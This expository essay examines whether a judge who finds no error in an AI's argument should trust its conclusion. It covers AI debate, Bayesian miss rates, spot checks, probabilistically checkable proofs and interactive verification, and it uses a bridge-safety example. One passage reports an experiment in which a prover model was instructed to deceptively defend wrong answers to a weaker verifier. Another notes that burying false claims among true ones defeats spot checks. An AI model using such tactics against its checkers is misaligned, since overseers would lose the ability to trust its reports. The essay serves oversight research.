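# Does finding no errors in a persuasive argument justify trusting its conclusion?

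## The claim that an argument can be trusted when no error is found

AI systems now give people arguments that those people could not have written and cannot fully check. Whether someone should believe such an argument after reading it and finding no errors is partly a question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and partly a practical question about how to supervise AI. Suppose a city official asks an AI system whether an old bridge can carry a new tram line. The system says it can and gives a forty-step argument that links survey measurements, properties of the steel and load calculations. The official reads every step and finds each one plausible, but could not have produced the argument and cannot redo the calculation in step 23. The official must still decide whether to trust the conclusion.

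The judge is the person or weaker AI that decides whether to accept a claim, in this case the official. An error is a false premise or a step that does not follow, serious enough that the argument no longer supports its conclusion. A wrong sign in step 23 may well count as an error, but a misspelt street name in step 12 does not.

Some sign errors are not caught before publication. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Few people can check work of this kind, and those who can have little time. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026),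 about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem earns belief only after mathematicians have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work, and that they have too little attention to do this when proofs arrive by the hundred.

### Judges who know less than the AI

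Scalable oversight covers methods by which a weaker judge supervises a more capable AI. This is difficult because, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the methods have to stay reliable even when the judge cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing.

In a consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. The term comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered questions about a short story they had not read. A consultant who had read the story, either a person or the language model GPT-4, argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. The judge could ask questions but saw only the excerpts the consultant chose to quote. The official with the forty steps is in much the same position. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc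 (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that people who ask a chatbot a question often are too.

In a debate, a second AI disputes the first one's answer before the judge decides. Researchers give the second AI different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), it is a critic, which looks for errors in the first AI's answer and works more like a verifier than an advocate for a rival answer.

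### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning that tempts the official runs as follows.

1. The judge examined the argument and found no error.
2. If the argument had contained an error, the examination would probably have found it.
3. So the argument probably contains no error.
4. An argument without error establishes its conclusion.
5. The conclusion it establishes is the claim that the judge has to decide on.

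The official then feels entitled to believe that the bridge can carry the trams.

"Examined" in Premise 1 covers very different activities, such as reading a step and finding it plausible, or recalculating it. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a mistake, however the AI answers. In their example, an organizer reviews a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements by picking one requirement at random and checking it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements, that minimum is only half a percent, but the organizer knows the figure. Questions that only ask the AI to clarify something can guide later checks but add no evidence themselves.

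The trouble with premise 2 is that the official who found forty steps plausible does not know the miss rate, the probability that an examination finds no error in an argument that contains one. The official cannot learn this rate from having read the argument without objection.

Premise 4 is close to true by definition when the argument is a mathematical proof, but it is less certain when the argument weighs evidence. Suppose the AI cites twelve sound inspection reports on the bridge and leaves out a thirteenth, in which an inspector found corrosion. Every sentence in the argument is true. One could still count the omission as an error, on the grounds that the last step, "so the bridge is in good condition", does not follow, but that is mostly a question of labels. Either way, an official could check every line against the records and never find the problem, because none of the lines mentions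 the thirteenth report.

Premise 5 fails when a sound argument answers a similar but different question. The forty steps might prove that the bridge can hold a stationary tram, when the city needs to know whether it can withstand trams braking on it all day. Mathematicians faced a version of this problem after the October release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements written in Lean matched the original problems. The steps in those proofs had been checked about as thoroughly as possible, but premise 5 had still not been established.

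### No error, none found, and none found by an opponent

"There is no error", "I found no error" and "my opponent found no error" are easy to confuse in conversation. Only the first is about the argument alone. The other two also depend on who looked, how hard they looked, and how skilled they were.

OpenAI's attempts at the ten First Proof problems show that an error can exist without being found. After hearing from experts, the company later judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, as dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported, but one it had been confident in turned out to be incorrect. Presumably its staff had seen no error in that proof when they published it. Among the October manuscripts, Leech and colleagues counted 14 that needed repairs, in addition to the three withdrawals, and they call this normal for mathematics at the research frontier.

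An opponent's failure to find an error can be better evidence than the judge's own, because the opponent may be far more able and has a stronger motive to look. The official might want the tram line, whereas a debater wins by refuting the argument. But the opponent's failure to find an error is informative only if the opponent really searched. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only on the assumption that the other side raised all the relevant criticisms. Someone who reads such a transcript accepts the unchallenged claims and judges the disputed one, without seeing for themselves why the answer is right. In the bridge case, the official would be trusting the opponent on thirty-nine steps and closely examining one.

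Michael and colleagues are cautious about trusting an argument because no one has found an error in it. They suggest that, since good but imperfect debaters will sometimes miss things, in the worst case a judge can decide only those debates in which one side has given positive proof of its position. They accept that this makes debate less powerful than in the original idea, where a failure to refute could itself serve as proof.

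Finding an error in an argument also doesn't prove that its conclusion is false. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes uses an invalid rule but gets the correct answer, 1/4. The sign error in the October manuscripts invalidated a proof but didn't show that the theorem was false. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that a judge who has to rule on the final answer can no longer rely on an argument after spotting a flaw in it, and may have to work out the correct answer independently. For the official, a mistake in step 23 leaves the question roughly as open as it was before the AI answered, although a capable system's failure to produce a good argument is some evidence that no good argument was available.

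### The 2018 proposal: harder to lie than to refute a lie

The best case for premise 2 is the original proposal for AI debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper observes that people can demonstrate some tasks, can only judge the results of others, and can't even judge the results of a third group, because a flaw in the answer may be too subtle to notice. It proposes that another AI point out the flaw. Since the alleged flaw may not be real, the first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something a person can judge.

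In the game, two AIs see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They take turns making brief statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information, so one side's win is the other's loss. An AI can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the rest stand. The method depends on what the three researchers call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Where it does hold, they hoped that both AIs would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could, and that training an AI against copies of itself would lead it to play that way.

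If the claim is right, premise 2 no longer depends on the judge's ability to spot mistakes, because the examiner is as capable as whoever made the argument and gains by finding what is wrong with it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches, the season or Hawaii. Irving and colleagues argue that one line of dispute out of a huge number can be enough because each side picked its strongest move at every turn, so a better objection would already have come up. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion program's move but can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at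 the end.

They also gave the idea a mathematical form. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that accepts or rejects. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle only the questions that are easy to compute. If one AI may supply an argument x, the judge can settle any question for which

∃x H(q, x),

that is, for which there is an argument that H accepts and, for a true answer, can check. Computer scientists call this class NP. Let an opponent reply with an objection y, and the condition becomes

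∃x ∀y H(q, x, y):

there is an argument that H still accepts whatever the objection. With more rounds the formula grows, and when their number may rise in proportion to some power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE to be far larger than NP.

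Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a dispute. Alice states how many primes there are up to about a trillion (2 to the power 40), and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After forty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to add and subtract until then, tests whether it is prime.

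The "for all y" in the formula is the strongest form of premise 2. If the best possible objection fails, every other objection fails too, so there is no error to find. The theorem guarantees this by assuming an opponent that plays perfectly and has unlimited computing power. In the example about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

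"AI Safety via Debate" offers only slight experimental evidence. An image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. Two programs that could see the whole image then revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The classifier's accuracy rose to 88.9%, but only to 74.4% when the program arguing for the false digit did not have to name it. The intuition, according to an OpenAI post about the work, is that an image probably contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. The experiment is a fair test of selective evidence, but it reveals little about false premises or invalid steps, since neither program could misreport a pixel.

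In an informal game between people, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the colour is wrong, Bob can win at once by revealing that pixel, so "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth". The honest player usually won. Bob's silence is excellent evidence in this game, but that depends on three conditions: Bob can see the picture, he needs only one pixel to refute a false claim, and the judge will recognise the refutation on sight.

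Irving and colleagues acknowledged that long technical arguments offer none of this for certain. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check by its logical form, without understanding the terms. Alice cannot change her claim about where the first mistake is once she has committed to it. The three researchers expected this to make readers uneasy, and they wondered whether a debater could include a statement with a hidden flaw that the other would fail to point out. They also warned that a judge may side with whatever they already believe, and that the debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice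 might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

Doubts about the central claim soon followed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasted solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, and noted that in debates about such choices, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano came to see the original hope as too optimistic after they had people debate physics problems and ran into obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can locate it, and the judge can hardly tell the argument from an honest one.

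## How much an unsuccessful search for errors should raise belief

Premise 2 of the official's reasoning was that an examination would probably have found an error if the argument had contained one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much confidence in the argument that premise can justify. The answer depends on the miss rate and on how common good arguments are, which the official never mentioned.

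### The weight of finding nothing

Call an argument sound if it contains no error, and say that it passes if the judge examines it and finds none. Let p be the share of sound arguments among those that an AI gives on questions of this kind. Let s be the share of sound arguments that pass, which is below 100% if the judge sometimes objects to a good step. The miss rate, m, is the share of flawed arguments that pass. Of all the arguments that the judge examines, a share ps are sound and pass, and a share (1 − p)m are flawed and pass. So the probability that an argument is sound, once it has passed, is

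ps / (ps + (1 − p)m).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Finding no error multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by s/m, where s is the probability that the judge passes a sound argument and m is the probability that the judge passes a flawed one. If the judge passes 90% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones, the odds are multiplied by nine, but if the judge passes 60% of flawed ones, the factor is only 1.5.

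Suppose a judge checks 200 arguments, half of them sound, and finds no errors in 90 of the 100 sound ones. If the judge also finds no errors in 10% of the flawed arguments, ten of those pass too, so 90 of the 100 that pass are sound and the judge can be 90% confident in an argument that passes. If this miss rate is 60%, sixty flawed arguments pass, and confidence falls to 90 in 150, or 60%. It falls further if only one argument in ten is sound, as might happen when an AI attempts problems at the edge of its ability. With the same 60% miss rate, 18 of the 20 sound arguments pass, along with 108 of the 180 flawed ones, and confidence is about 14%. An argument that passes is then probably flawed, even though the judge has read just as carefully as before. Lowering the miss rate to 10% would raise confidence only to 50%.

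Finding no errors in an argument is evidence that it is sound whenever sound arguments pass more often than flawed ones, but the evidence may be very weak. If half of the arguments are sound, and a judge misses the errors in 60% of flawed arguments and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, three arguments in four will pass. Because a pass is so likely in advance, it raises the probability that an argument is sound only from 50% to 60%. An objection from the same judge would lower it to 20%.

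If sound and flawed arguments pass the examination equally often, a pass should not change the judge's confidence, and if flawed ones pass more often, it should lower it. Anything that makes flawed arguments harder to fault, such as an AI choosing the most convincing of many drafts, makes a pass less reason for confidence.

### How often AI checkers miss errors

Few judges know their own miss rate, but researchers have measured it for AI systems that check mathematical proofs. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two fairly weak models judge valid and invalid solutions without reference answers or a formal proof checker. They chose weak models to imitate a checker facing problems beyond its ability. In one method, the model judged each solution 16 times, and the researchers set the number of objections needed for rejection so that the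 model rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions.

Under that rule, the model gpt-oss-120b let through about 62% of the invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. On research problems from First Proof, the set that OpenAI also attempted, it let through 64%. A pass from this checker would justify about 60% confidence if half of the solutions were valid, and 14% if one in ten were. To find one valid solution, a human expert would have to read an average of seven passed solutions if one solution in ten were valid, and 68 if one in a hundred were. The true figures are probably a little worse, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on.

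Rereading an argument helps less than it would if each reading missed errors independently. In that case, if each reading missed 60% of flawed arguments, ten readings together would miss only 0.6%. Nie and colleagues raised the number of model judgments per solution from 1 to 64 and found that the share of invalid solutions caught rose at first and then levelled off. More judgments give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but a model that can't identify why a step is wrong will usually miss the error the next time too.

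Nie and colleagues also describe a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers had missed it, as had leading AI models in twelve rounds of review. If each round independently had a 60% chance of missing an error, the error would get through all twelve about 0.2% of the time. One case can't establish a rate, especially when the researchers report it because their own tool caught the mistake, but it fits the levelling-off in the experiment.

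Not knowing the miss rate has a similar effect. Suppose that sound arguments always pass, and that the official thinks it equally likely that their own readings miss 10% of flawed arguments or 90% of them. The chance that a flawed argument passes ten readings is then the average of 0.1^10 and 0.9^10, or about 17%, because an official who is a poor reader of this kind of argument is poor in all ten readings. Starting from even odds, ten clean readings leave the official about 85% confident that the argument is sound. Using the average miss rate of 50% for each reading would wrongly put the chance at 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and the official's confidence at 99.9%.

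A better method of checking lowers the miss rate. Nie and colleagues used one stage to propose possible errors, in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller pieces of it, and another to judge whether each proposed error was real and serious. After they trained the second stage, gpt-oss-120b missed only 10% of invalid solutions on the Putnam problems, but it still missed 38% on the research problems. If a solution is initially as likely to be valid as invalid, passing this check justifies 90% confidence in it on the Putnam problems and 72% on the research problems, although the checker is the same. So we can't assume that a miss rate measured on familiar material will hold for unfamiliar material. An official with an excellent record of catching mistakes in road budgets may be poor at catching mistakes about metal fatigue, and we would have to test the official on something like engineering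 arguments with planted errors to find out.

Confidence that an argument is sound is also different from confidence in its conclusion. Nie and colleagues replaced the weak models with stronger ones and found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the papers were corrected. As long as premises 4 and 5 hold, a conclusion is at least as likely to be true as its argument is to be sound. If an argument that passes the search is 60% likely to be sound, and half of the flawed arguments that pass have true conclusions, the conclusion is 80% likely to be true. But the judge needs other evidence for the extra 20 percentage points, such as the AI's record on similar questions, because a flawed argument doesn't provide any.

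### Checking a sample of the steps

Instead of reading all forty steps and nodding, the official could pick a few and recalculate them properly. This is a spot check, an examination of a sample of an argument's steps instead of all of them. Its great advantage is that the judge can work out the miss rate. If an argument has n steps, f of them wrong, and the judge picks b steps at random and never makes a mistake in checking them, the probability of missing every error is

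C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of n. For a single error this is just 1 − b/n. With one error among 1,000 steps, 50 random checks find it 5% of the time. The miss rate is 95%, and a clean result raises confidence from 50% to 51%. If a fifth of the steps are wrong, the picture changes completely: ten checks all miss with a probability of about 0.8^10, or 11%, so they find an error 89% of the time.

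In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) apply this formula to AI-written summaries and reports, where a reviewer has time to check only a few of the claims. In their main example, half of the texts are reliable and the other half each contain two false claims. The table shows the results for texts of increasing length.

| Claims in the text | Flawed texts that pass 5 checks | Confidence after a pass | Checks needed for 80% confidence | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
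|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

A longer text is more likely to pass spot checks, so passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct. An AI or a human author can easily exploit this by surrounding false claims with true ones. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the text. When a fifth of the claims in a flawed text are false at every length, confidence after five clean checks drops only from 82% to 76% as the text gets longer. Errors are therefore hardest to catch in a text that is almost entirely right, which is what one would expect from a capable AI. Bańka and Chudziak also simulated spot checks on claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results followed the formula closely. This was almost guaranteed, because the simulation treated the datasets' labels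 as the verdicts of a reviewer who never errs, and a real reviewer would miss more errors.

How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a good argument brings a gain V and accepting a bad one a loss L, acceptance is worthwhile on average only when the probability that the argument is good is at least L/(V + L). This threshold is 99% for a city that would lose 99 times as much from a collapsed bridge as it would gain from a tram line. If the argument for the line has a thousand steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one error, an official would have to check 990 steps without finding an error before approving the line.

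### One bad link, and proofs in which it cannot hide

Spot checks work worst on an argument in which every step is needed, because a single wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion and is also the hardest error for a sample to find. They work better on an estimate of how many people will ride the tram, based on 1,000 separate passenger counts. One bad count hardly matters. A large share of the counts would usually have to be wrong to throw the estimate off seriously, and a handful of random checks would then catch some of them.

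Checking a sample of steps can show that most are right, but a chain of reasoning needs all of them to be right. Even very reliable steps may not be enough. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. Checking fifty steps at random and finding no errors doesn't rule out much, since this would still happen about one time in twenty if 57 of the 1,000 steps were wrong.

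A single bad step can invalidate an ordinary mathematical proof. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* gives the example of the familiar false proofs that 1 = 2, in which every line is correct except one. It also describes a format, found by computer scientists, in which a proof of a false statement has errors in so many places that a reader can detect the problem from a few randomly chosen symbols. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, imagines a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long, which colleagues would need years to verify. A computer can rewrite the proof in this format without making it enormously longer. A correct proof then always passes the check. If the statement is false, a reader who examines 300 bits (each a 0 or a 1) of any text the mathematician submits will be fooled with a probability of only about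 2^−100.

The rewriting first turns the question "does this statement have a proof of at most this length?" into a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition involves only three variables, and a proof becomes a choice of values that meets every condition. A critic can already point out an error by naming one failed condition, but finding that condition is still hard. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* explains that, even for a false statement, it is always easy to construct values that meet all the conditions but one. Someone who tests one of n conditions at random may then have only about a 1/n chance of finding the failed one.

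So the author has to write down the values in a code that spreads each of them widely. One such code turns the values 1, 0, 1 into a list of eight entries, one for every possible selection from the three. Each entry records whether the selected values add up to an even or an odd number. Changing the middle value to 1 flips every entry whose selection includes it, which is half the list. Changing any other single value also flips half the list, however many values there are.

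A cheat might hand over a list that doesn't encode anything. To detect this, the reader picks two selections of values at random and checks whether their entries add up, in the even-odd sense, to the entry for the values that lie in exactly one of them. If a fraction δ of the list would have to change to make it a proper encoding, this test fails with a probability of at least δ/2. Further random tests check whether the encoded values meet the original conditions. The list doubles in length with every extra value, so this simple code makes it far too long to be practical. The proof rewriting that Arora describes uses more compact codes, many of them built from polynomials.

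A test of matrix multiplication, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, illustrates the principle. A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying the 20-by-20 matrices A and B gives C. If one of C's 400 entries is wrong, recalculating a random entry has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. The judge can instead draw a random column t of twenty zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, because a wrong entry in C is multiplied by one digit of t, and whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two possible values can make the results agree. The probability that five such tests all miss the error is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

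Arguments in ordinary language have no such structure. Arora notes that a proof must be in a formal language before a computer can rewrite it, and by then a computer can usually check every line. Repeating the steps of an English argument in many places wouldn't help, because the writer could leave the bad step in only one of them. Encoding the case for the bridge also wouldn't have added the missing corrosion report.

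### Adding up checks that are weak on their own

A judge who can't get a proof rewritten may still be able to make a long series of small checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks a judge needs to limit the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that the judge accepts. The calculation requires no assumption about how common true claims are.

The judge starts with an evidence value of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the judge divides this value by q, the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. The judge accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false acceptance rate the judge will tolerate. If the limit is 5%, the value has to reach 20. The judge rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, or if time runs out first.

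This works because the evidence value behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on every check. If the claim is false, each bet wins with probability at most q and pays 1/q times the stake, and otherwise the gambler loses everything, so the money doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. This limit holds even if an AI adapts its answers to everything the judge has asked so far, as long as the chance of winning never exceeds q at any point in the conversation.

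The human may make mistakes too. If the judge carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, the worst case is that every botched check ends in a pass. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass divides the evidence value by this larger number instead, so it earns less.

The conference organizer example shows how many checks such a guarantee can require. With 100 requirements, a schedule that contains a conflict can pass one random check with a probability of up to 99/100. An organizer who never makes mistakes therefore needs 299 random checks to bring the probability of missing the conflict, 0.99^n after n checks, down to 0.05 or below. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would have settled the matter, while 299 random checks cover only about 95 different requirements on average, most of them more than once.

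A fallible organizer needs more passes, 332 if they carry out 90% of checks correctly. If only one question in five is a random draw and the rest follow up on suspicious-looking entries, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-ups have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. An organizer with time for only twenty questions can't get the evidence value above about 1.2, even if every check is correct and every question is a random draw. The matrix test gives much stronger evidence because an error anywhere makes it fail half the time, so five passes multiply the evidence value by 32.

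Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, since the AI may answer inadequately or the judge may misread a good answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect for the matrix test, assuming that the AI and the human each do their part correctly about 99% of the time. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Five tests meet both limits. Four are too few to meet the limit on false claims, and six no longer guarantee the limit on true ones. In the same example, a person who multiplies the matrices once in full gets it wrong about 6% of the time, which misses the 5% limit, although a correct multiplication would catch every error. The 99% and 6% figures are assumptions about how demanding the work is, and the researchers have not tested them on people.

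All of this depends on knowing each check's minimum chance of exposing a false claim. The organizer can work that out only because they listed every requirement before the conversation began. The bound on human error must be just as firm. A reviewer's average success rate is not enough, because an AI could give accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. The official in the bridge case has neither the minimum chance nor the bound on error. They could pick steps at random from the forty, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an old bridge can fail, and there may be no record that settles how well its steel has aged.

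Even where the guarantee holds, a 5% limit on false acceptance can leave an accepted claim much less than 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on the share of all claims that are true. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, about 95% of the accepted claims are true. If one in ten is true, about 67% of the accepted claims are true.

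### Acceptance rates when one AI questions another

A judge questioning an AI usually asks about whatever looks weakest and stops when satisfied, rather than following a rule like this. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) simulated that kind of review with an AI in each role. A prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and backed it with three to five sub-claims. A verifier, often a smaller model, then accepted, rejected or challenged the weakest sub-claim, for up to twelve rounds. The verifier saw the prover's stated argument but not its private reasoning.

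Zhang and colleagues later counted how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged, separately for true and false answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other 513 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection. The last column divides the acceptance rate for true answers by the rate for false ones. By Bayes' theorem, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is true by this ratio.

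| Prover and verifier | Questions | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 0.8 |
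| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 2.0 |

Some of these counts are small, and the Gemini pair on GPQA Diamond gave only eight false answers, too few for a reliable rate. The models are also no longer the strongest available. The two rows for Sonnet and Haiku still illustrate how much depends on the material. On GPQA Diamond, 94% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right, but 76% of Sonnet's first answers were already right before Haiku asked anything. Starting from even odds, the same acceptance would justify only 82% confidence.

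On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. Sonnet's first answers were right 19% of the time overall and 15% of the time when Haiku accepted them. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that accepted answers were more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so challenged only the ones it partly understood. Such a review would look much like a good one to an outsider, since it would still contain pointed questions and answers that satisfied the questioner.

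The researchers also tested deliberate deception by telling Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and instructing it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 defences (6%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing throughout, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A better strategy might deceive Haiku more often, so neither figure is the upper limit that the guarantee needs.

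Both rates are lower than the 15% at which Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes. The comparison is rough because it includes only 47 honest mistakes, but a plausible explanation is that the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to every question, including easy ones that Haiku could answer correctly. Sonnet's honest mistakes were presumably concentrated on questions that were hard for both models. If so, a judge that is good at catching deliberate lies on a mixed set of questions may be considerably worse at catching an AI's honest mistakes.

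## Whether one must accept an argument one cannot refute

People often reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it, and they are often right. The official in the bridge example may still feel obliged to accept the forty steps, because rejecting them without finding an error looks stubborn. In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, a walker must first get halfway, then cover half of the remaining distance, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of stages, so nobody can cross a room. Mathematicians took more than two thousand years to explain rigorously how infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one, and philosophers still disagree about whether this fully answers Zeno. In the meantime, nobody had a good reason to doubt that people cross rooms.

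School pupils are in a similar position when they see a familiar false proof that 1 = 2. The proof starts from two equal nonzero numbers, a and b.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factorise)
5. a + b = b (divide by a − b)
6. 2b = b (because a = b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide by b)

Line 5 divides by a − b, which is zero. A pupil who doesn't notice this can still be certain that the proof is wrong, because its conclusion is false and so there must be an error somewhere. The official, by contrast, sees no error and infers that the conclusion is true.

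### Plato's rule and Fantl's exception

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl asks how far the pupil's kind of reasoning extends. He first defines open-mindedness toward an argument, and calls his definition the Platonic conception because characters in Plato's dialogues often agree that they must either refute a claim or accept it. Under this definition, open-minded people don't let fear, prejudice or wishful thinking get in the way of an argument, and don't unreasonably break the ordinary rules of careful inquiry. They are also willing to be significantly persuaded if they spend a good deal of time on the argument, find its steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. Someone who lacks this willingness is closed-minded, however careful and unprejudiced they are.

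An argument about the assassination of President Kennedy illustrates the definition. Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so some people argue that three shots needed 6.9 seconds, longer than the official 5.6 seconds. The standard reply is that the clock starts with the first shot, which leaves only two intervals, or 4.6 seconds. Fantl calls someone closed-minded if they follow this reply, agree with every step and admit that they can't fault it, but still won't change their mind. In this case, the refusal is clearly a mistake.

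Fantl accepts the Platonic conception as a description of open-mindedness, but denies that people should always be open-minded. He calls an argument apparently flawless if someone has examined it, finds each step compelling and has at most a vague idea of where it might go wrong. He claims that people can sometimes still know something after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it. Few would deny this about Zeno's paradoxes, but Fantl extends it to disputed matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

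Fantl's reasoning starts from how easily clever people can fool us. Suppose someone knows a controversial fact outside their own field. Because the fact is controversial, able people are devising arguments against it, and because it is outside this person's field, some of those arguments will use methods the person can't assess. They should therefore expect there to be an argument against the fact in which they would find no flaw. If they know the fact despite expecting this, actually meeting such an argument often tells them too little that is new to destroy their knowledge. Fantl asks which would be the greater miracle, that a well-supported belief is false or that somebody has devised a misleading argument he can't fault, and says the second happens to him all the time. He allows that a belief with only just enough support to count as knowledge may not survive meeting such an argument.

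The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne is less optimistic. He describes a person who thought hard about economics fifteen years ago, and who now searches for recent work and gets thousands of results. Their old reasons still seem right to them, but Ballantyne thinks their belief is no longer rational, because they now know of a large body of evidence they haven't seen. Fantl describes the disagreement as one of scope, and gives the example of someone who knows that the Holocaust happened and hasn't read the large literature denying it. The cases differ because deniers would have written their books whatever the evidence, whereas a large body of serious economic research against a belief would be surprising if the belief were true.

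### What a novice can know

Fantl argues that a lack of skill can help someone retain knowledge. He would expect to find no flaw in a misleading statistical argument for psychic powers, because he isn't trained to spot one. Since he would often miss the flaws in such arguments, failing to find one is weak evidence for the conclusion. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a conclusion is false, and any argument for a true conclusion would be sound. If they find no flaw in 90% of sound arguments and 60% of misleading ones, failing to find a flaw should lower their confidence only to 98.5%. An expert who starts with the same confidence, but finds no flaw in 90% of sound arguments and 5% of misleading ones, should drop to about 85%.

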